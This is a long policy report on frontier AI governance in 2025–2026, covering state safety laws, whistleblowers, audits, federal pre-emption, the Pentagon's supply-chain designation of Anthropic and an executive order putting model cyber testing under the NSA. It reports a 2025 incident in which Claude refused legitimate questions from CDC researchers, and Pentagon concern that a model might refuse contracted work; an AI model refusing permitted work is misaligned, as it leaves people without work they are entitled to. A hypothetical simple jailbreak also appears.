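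| Who sees the results? | AI Office; public gets summaries in some cases | Public gets framework and transparency reports; emergency office gets incident reports | Same for the public; financial regulator gets incident reports | Same for the public, plus rules on publishing audit results; emergency agency and attorney general get incident reports |
| Who answers for failure? | Company: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Company: up to $1 million per violation | Company: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Company: up to $1 million, then $3 million |

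The state laws make more information public than the European code does, but they give regulators fewer grounds to act. No American state can stop a release under these laws. A company complies if it publishes its threshold and sticks to it, even if that threshold is recklessly high. It can also reduce its legal risk by writing a vague framework, since a vague promise is hard to break. The European code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office can object to a weak one.

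### Protection for whistleblowers

*A Right to Warn*, which AI company employees published in 2024, objected that the law protected people who reported crimes but not people who reported dangers. SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. It protects staff who tell their employer or the authorities about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Staff are protected even if the danger breaks no law. Developers may not forbid or punish such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for them, tell the person who made the report every month what has been done, and brief their directors every quarter.

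SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher like Jan Leike would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across a problem by accident might not, and contractors don't. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. A general loss of confidence, which was Daniel Kokotajlo's reason for leaving OpenAI, might not meet that standard. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

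The leaders of the European drafting group thought the EU's protections had gaps too, and asked for a dedicated channel to the AI Office. The office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025.

### Who checks the checkers

An early version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Two other Californian bills of 2025 dealt with who would do such work. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. The original bill would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. This would have been a strong incentive to get certified, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. The more modest AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors,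 a way to report their misconduct and limits on their taking jobs with companies they had audited.

Illinois requires the audits but has no such licensing system. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. That is accurate, but the auditor checks whether a company complied with its own framework and does not test the model. The audit can reveal that a company skipped an evaluation its framework required, but a company whose framework requires very little can do very little and still comply.

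The other difficulty is that the developer pays the auditor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December 2026 that his state was considering compulsory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked what an AI audit would measure and against which standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can at least apply agreed accounting rules.

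### Washington against the states

The developers' trade groups would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Congress could give them that through pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. If it displaced the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have the duties those laws impose. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

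President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge those laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made that point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and hardly any federal law covers frontier models.

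The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated decisions rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, though Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law from the time he signed it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's has no force where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

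Informal pressure worked faster in Utah. Fiefia's bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Despite the White House's opposition to his bill, Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

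In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that companies would also use the freeze in court against other state measures. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills and on 23 July introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act.

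That bill goes further than any of the state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would no longer decide their contents alone. Large developers would have to pass a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. The bill also counts any unauthorised access to model weights as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

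A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. No other federal body, including the security agencies that Trump gave a role in testing under Executive Order 14409, could restrict a model on these grounds.

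Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted licensed verifiers, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. This objection is reasonable, because officials who must wait for an emergency will have little time to act and an incentive to doubt that one has arrived. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. The bill gave officials 180 days to write the main rules, and during that time developers might have had no regulator overseeing them.

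As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The clause's prospects changed in the November elections, when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would displace weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

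In September, Obernolte still hoped for a combined bill and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and bills that don't pass before a Congress ends in January must be reintroduced in the next one. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. In July, the law firm Crowell & Moring had concluded in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". State laws can have this effect because a developer can hardly run a separate safety programme for California alone.

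### What the companies wanted and what they spent

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would displace state ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year ban on state laws as too blunt and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

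The companies also split over SB 53. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large developer to endorse it. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a testing agreement with CAISI. Under that proposal, California would have accepted a voluntary agreement with a federal evaluator in place of a duty under its own law. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI and Meta both spoke well of it.

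Federal lobbying reports give only a rough idea of the scale of this lobbying, because they cover every issue a company raises with the federal government. In 2024 Meta reported spending about $24 million, Google's parent company Alphabet about $15 million, OpenAI $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent around $3 million in 2025. Companies also lobby through trade groups such as CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate based on the group's own assumptions.

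Election spending soon far exceeded these sums. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state-by-state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting in a personal capacity. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By early 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own funds for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

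Anthropic funded the side that wants more regulation, but its interest is partly commercial. Its safety programme is a selling point, and a law that made every large competitor publish a framework would impose costs on them that Anthropic already bears.

### Whose standards became law

Critics can argue that these laws lock in the standards of the companies they are meant to restrain. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a late draft of the European code with the published documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. One would expect such heavy overlap if companies had captured the drafters, but also if sensible drafters had looked for measures that somebody had already tried.

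Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Its origins therefore don't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. The law's revenue threshold also spares small firms, which makes it a poor way to keep newcomers out. A newcomer that grows past the threshold must write a framework, but it doesn't have to adopt Anthropic's.

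The provisions that legislators took out are better evidence for the charge. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would both have forbidden some releases, even if the company's own framework allowed them. Large developers or their trade groups fought both bills, and neither ban became law. Most of the duties that did become law were ones the leading companies already claimed to fulfil. By September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates supported.

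Defenders reply that nobody else had workable standards. That was largely true in 2023 and 2024, when government institutes were only starting to test models and write guidance. A legislature that set its own thresholds for biological or cyber risk would probably have got them wrong and taken years to correct them. Schruers' question about what an audit should measure suggests that the problem remained in December 2026.

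But the reply only justifies borrowing the companies' standards as a starting point, not letting each company move its own threshold afterwards. China's regulators set numerical pass marks for chatbots in 2024, although forbidden content is much easier to count than help with a weapon. UK AISI has tested several generations of models and could advise on where to set a threshold. New York's new office can write rules and could try to set a public minimum from 2027, but a rule much stricter than California's would face the same opposition as the first RAISE Act.

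## Early 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Governments also buy AI, and a large customer can press a developer to loosen its safety limits. Early in 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the military could use its model Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

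### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Besides building safeguards into Claude, Anthropic requires customers to agree to a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the version for national security work, the software that looks for harmful use could not block anything. It only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these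 two bans. They were also separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company revised in February 2026.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the banned weapons use, given how grave mistakes could be. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

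On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop doing business with it. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, on which Biden had based his reporting rules, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they treated Claude as both too risky to use and too important to do without.

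Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on them six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

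Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon confirmed the designation on 5 March, in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted.

### What a designation does

The Pentagon used two laws. The older one, Section 3252 of Title 10, grew out of congressional concern in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The secretary must first consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

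The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It allows agencies to exclude a supplier from their contracts and from subcontracts under them, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, said the Act is rarely used and pointed out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

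Legally, both designations cover only work for the Pentagon. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation applied only to using Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract. An aircraft maker with military contracts could still use Claude to write software for its airliners. Hegseth's announcement would have forbidden that too, but the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him that power.

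The measures still worried customers. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic how they would be affected, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026, but a court blocked the broadest measures within a month. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer that sold mainly to military contractors might have gone out of business within the first month.

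The measures also affected government safety experts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for dangerous nuclear conversations, sent the company stop-work orders and paused work that used its models. It is unclear whether the pause included the classifier.

### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

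| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and both directives | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Latest known step | Ruling still in effect in late September | 18 November: government opposes a rehearing |

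In San Francisco, the government's case depended on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could not access, change or shut down a model after handing it over. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

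Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech under the First Amendment and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that a law about sabotage did not cover a supplier that argued openly over its terms. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during the Iran war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But they held that the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic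 does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The majority relied more than Lin had on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which a contract cannot simply switch off. Part of the evidence was a 2025 incident in which Claude refused questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work that the contract allowed. The incident only weakly supports that fear, since Lin had noted that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. But it does show that a refusal meant for the general public can obstruct legitimate government work without any malice on Anthropic's part.

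Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government replied that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. By October, the Pentagon said it had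 stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that military policy should be set by people accountable to voters. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, Congress writes the laws that bind those forces, and courts can enforce those laws, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own moral limits, officers would have to follow dozens of companies' rules, and a company could change military policy by changing its terms of service. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless in an emergency.

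The limits also raise a practical concern about reliability, because a commander who has planned around a model may discover its limits only when it refuses a task. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management, and that the Pentagon's suppliers are largely weapons developers (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview). The restrictions he described go well beyond the two uses that Lin found Anthropic had refused.

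Anthropic's best argument is that it set terms for its own product and did not ask to command anything. It also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A developer learns where its model fails by training and testing it, and can act on that knowledge by restricting use. A limit to "lawful" uses is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and surveillance law predates the technology.

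The punishment could affect safety teams at every company that sells to the government. Suppose testers find that a model often mistakes civilians for soldiers and recommend that the contract forbid using it to choose targets. Executives would once have weighed that advice against the value of one contract. Now they must also consider whether insisting on the limit could shut the company out of all military work, including work for other contractors. Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

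Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade groups did the same, including CCIA, which usually argues against state AI laws.

The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. An elected government can decide how its forces fight without being entitled to every company's product on its own terms, and it could have simply stopped using Claude. The best reason for going further is that Claude might return inside a subcontractor's product. But Lin found that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to deal with it. The Pentagon probably didn't need the designation to control its own systems. But as long as the September ruling stands, it can use a designation against the next supplier that refuses its terms.

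### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns. Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025, followed by OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In February xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses of Grok on classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two principles, no mass surveillance at home and human responsibility for the use of force. The published wording was looser. It allowed all lawful purposes and barred the model from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would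 keep running its own safety software, with cleared staff involved. In a leaked memo, Amodei called this "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

In April, Google reached an agreement for classified work. The Information reported that the agreement allowed use for any lawful government purpose. The contract stated that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

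The Pentagon lost little when one developer refused, because other capable models were on sale. If a company withholds its product from a use it considers unsafe, the military can turn to a competitor's model unless the competitors refuse too or Congress writes the limit into law.

### The Pentagon's own tests

The Pentagon could already check Claude without trusting Anthropic. Before any new version entered its systems, the department and the cloud companies that hosted Claude tested it with prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests, according to Lin's order. Unlike CAISI, the Pentagon can reject a model that does badly, because it is a customer, but this only keeps the model out of the Pentagon's own systems.

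These tests measure whether Claude does the military's work well, and a model could pass them all and still help a criminal make a weapon. The lawsuits did not depend on any test result either. The government produced no test that Claude had failed, and Anthropic relied on its own testing when it said that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. The dispute is therefore poor evidence on whether state evaluators are more rigorous or more independent than company safety teams. The rulings also do not explain why Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed from CAISI that year.

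Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's help. In April, a month after the designation, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael himself told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair flaws in software.

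## June to August 2026: the executive order that puts model testing under security agencies

Mythos, the model that Emil Michael called a national security moment, also changed the Trump administration's policy on testing. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked the reporting duty Biden had imposed on developers, and his officials had promised them less interference ever since. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, inviting developers to show the government their most capable hacking models before almost anyone else and letting the director of an intelligence agency decide which models those are.

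### Why the White House changed course

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aggregator Particle News reported that there were about 40 to 50 of them. It also relayed Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

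Anthropic restricted the release because someone who can find a software flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. Repairs are slow, since the software's maker has to write them and then every hospital and bank that runs the software has to install them. If criminals get the model on the same day as the defenders, they can attack before the repairs are in place, so a restricted release gives the defenders a head start.

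Under Project Glasswing, however, Anthropic alone decided who got the head start. White House officials grew more worried after the company's warning about Mythos, according to The Journal. By early May they had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their first plans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block their release.

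The government already had an experienced civilian tester, CAISI. On 5 May it announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and its newest agreements allowed testing in classified settings. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the plans for an executive order appeared to favour the intelligence agencies.

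### The signing that Trump called off

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him. That morning he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published a leaked draft and relayed two explanations from Politico. One was that the leading chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies. The other was that David Sacks had spoken to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. But other Trump allies, Steve Bannon and more than 60 fellow conservatives, had written to him asking him to sign and calling for more oversight.

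Trump signed twelve days later. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost identical to the leaked draft, though the Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) described the earlier version as broader. The only large change to the part on frontier models cut the government's period of access from up to 90 days to up to 30. A smaller change requires officials to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, instead of just the director, which adds a cabinet member's name but no power. The draft already contained the ban on compulsory licensing, word for word.

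The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after the cut. It also notes that he had given up his post as White House AI czar in March. Officials could evidently fix the delay he objected to, but they did nothing more about his fear of compulsion. The compromise left testers with less time. In a month, they may have to find a model's dangerous abilities, agree with its developer on how serious they are, and see that someone repairs the weaknesses, which the Brennan Center thought was a lot to settle in 30 days.

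### Who does what under section 3

Three cabinet members share the lead under section 3 of the order, which deals with frontier models: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. CISA helps civilian agencies and private companies defend theirs. Trump gave these officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

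While designing the benchmark, they must consult the White House's National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The NSA director then decides the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, other Pentagon officials and the director of CISA, but is not required to consult Commerce or the Treasury. CAISI's staff can therefore advise on the design of the tests, through NIST, but have no guaranteed say in where the NSA sets the threshold. Michael Kratsios had argued in 2025 that NIST should do less of this kind of testing, though he had expected companies, not an intelligence agency, to take it over.

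Read strictly, the order gives the NSA director power over the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Someone has to apply it, and the order names nobody else. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, takes the director's power to include designating models, and other lawyers have read it the same way.

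Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of this step. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted him as writing that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He is right about opting out when a model is already on sale, because the NSA can test it like any other customer. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over. The label also imposes no duties by itself.

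Everything after the designation is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered. It may give the government early access, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and guard against insider theft. It may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model before everyone else.

The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners. In another section, Trump told CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, so these operators are presumably candidates. Early access is valuable because a bank can use it to repair its systems before its rivals can, and a security company can use it to sell a better product. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the order may create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models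 first.

By July companies were losing control of the access lists. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that such lists would now need explicit government approval. But a White House official told CNBC that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

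### The bar on licensing and its limits

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore can't cite the order as authority for blocking a release, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

They used one of those powers ten days after the signing, on 12 June, when a bureau of the Commerce Department invoked export controls and told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline, as Fortune (2026) reported, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. Commerce has only an advisory role in the NSA's tests, but the power it used was stronger than any Trump gave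 the NSA under section 3.

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, began with a limited preview on 26 June and released the model more widely on 9 July. The company said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

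It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. The Brennan Center argued that developers know they may face legal and financial retaliation if they go ahead without government approval, and OpenAI had just seen two of Anthropic's models disappear from the market. Levi and colleagues more mildly warned developers that staying out of the framework might hurt their chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners themselves. Executives who weigh those risks may treat a voluntary review as compulsory, and they have no licensing law to cite if officials ask for too much.

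### What the thirty days come before

Under the order, the government would get models up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the period correctly, but many news reports wrongly counted the 30 days back from public release, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and the opening line of Mitchell's report on the signing. The order sets no minimum or maximum time between release to the partners and release to the public.

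Suppose a developer finishes a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, in early October 2026, and its safety team finds that the model can break into well-defended networks.

| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The developer asks whether the model is covered | Developer |
| 12 October | The NSA answers that it is | NSA director |
| 19 October | Government testers get access | Developer |
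| 18 November | Chosen hospitals, banks and software makers get access | Developer, choosing partners with the government |
| 16 December | The public gets access | Developer |

The government gets the model 58 days before the public. If the thirty days were counted back from the public release, the testers would get it on 16 November, two days before the partners, and would have almost no time to judge which partners could safely use it or what safeguards those partners needed. The week between the question and the NSA's answer is a guess, because the order sets no deadline for a reply. A slow reply would delay the launch or shorten the tests.

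Suppose the testers discover on 10 November that a simple jailbreak defeats the model's safeguards. They can tell the developer, who will probably want to fix the fault before hospitals start using the model. If the developer refuses, section 3 doesn't allow the testers to stop the release, and they would need another law, such as the export controls that Commerce used against Anthropic. The order also doesn't cover what happens if the tests are unfinished on 18 November, but the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

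Suppose instead that the tests go well, and in January criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. The order would not require the NSA to tell the public what it had found. The NSA would not have had to tell the developer either, because officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Trump also stated that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer who thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model would have to sue under another law, probably without seeing the benchmark.

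### What the August framework added

Officials met their deadline for the voluntary framework, which covers how and on what terms developers bring models to the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff showed the finished version to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

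The companies at that meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. It is less clear which of them have since submitted a model. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). OpenAI is the clearest case, because Sam Altman called the government's voluntary review of GPT-6 Astra a "productive process" early in September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

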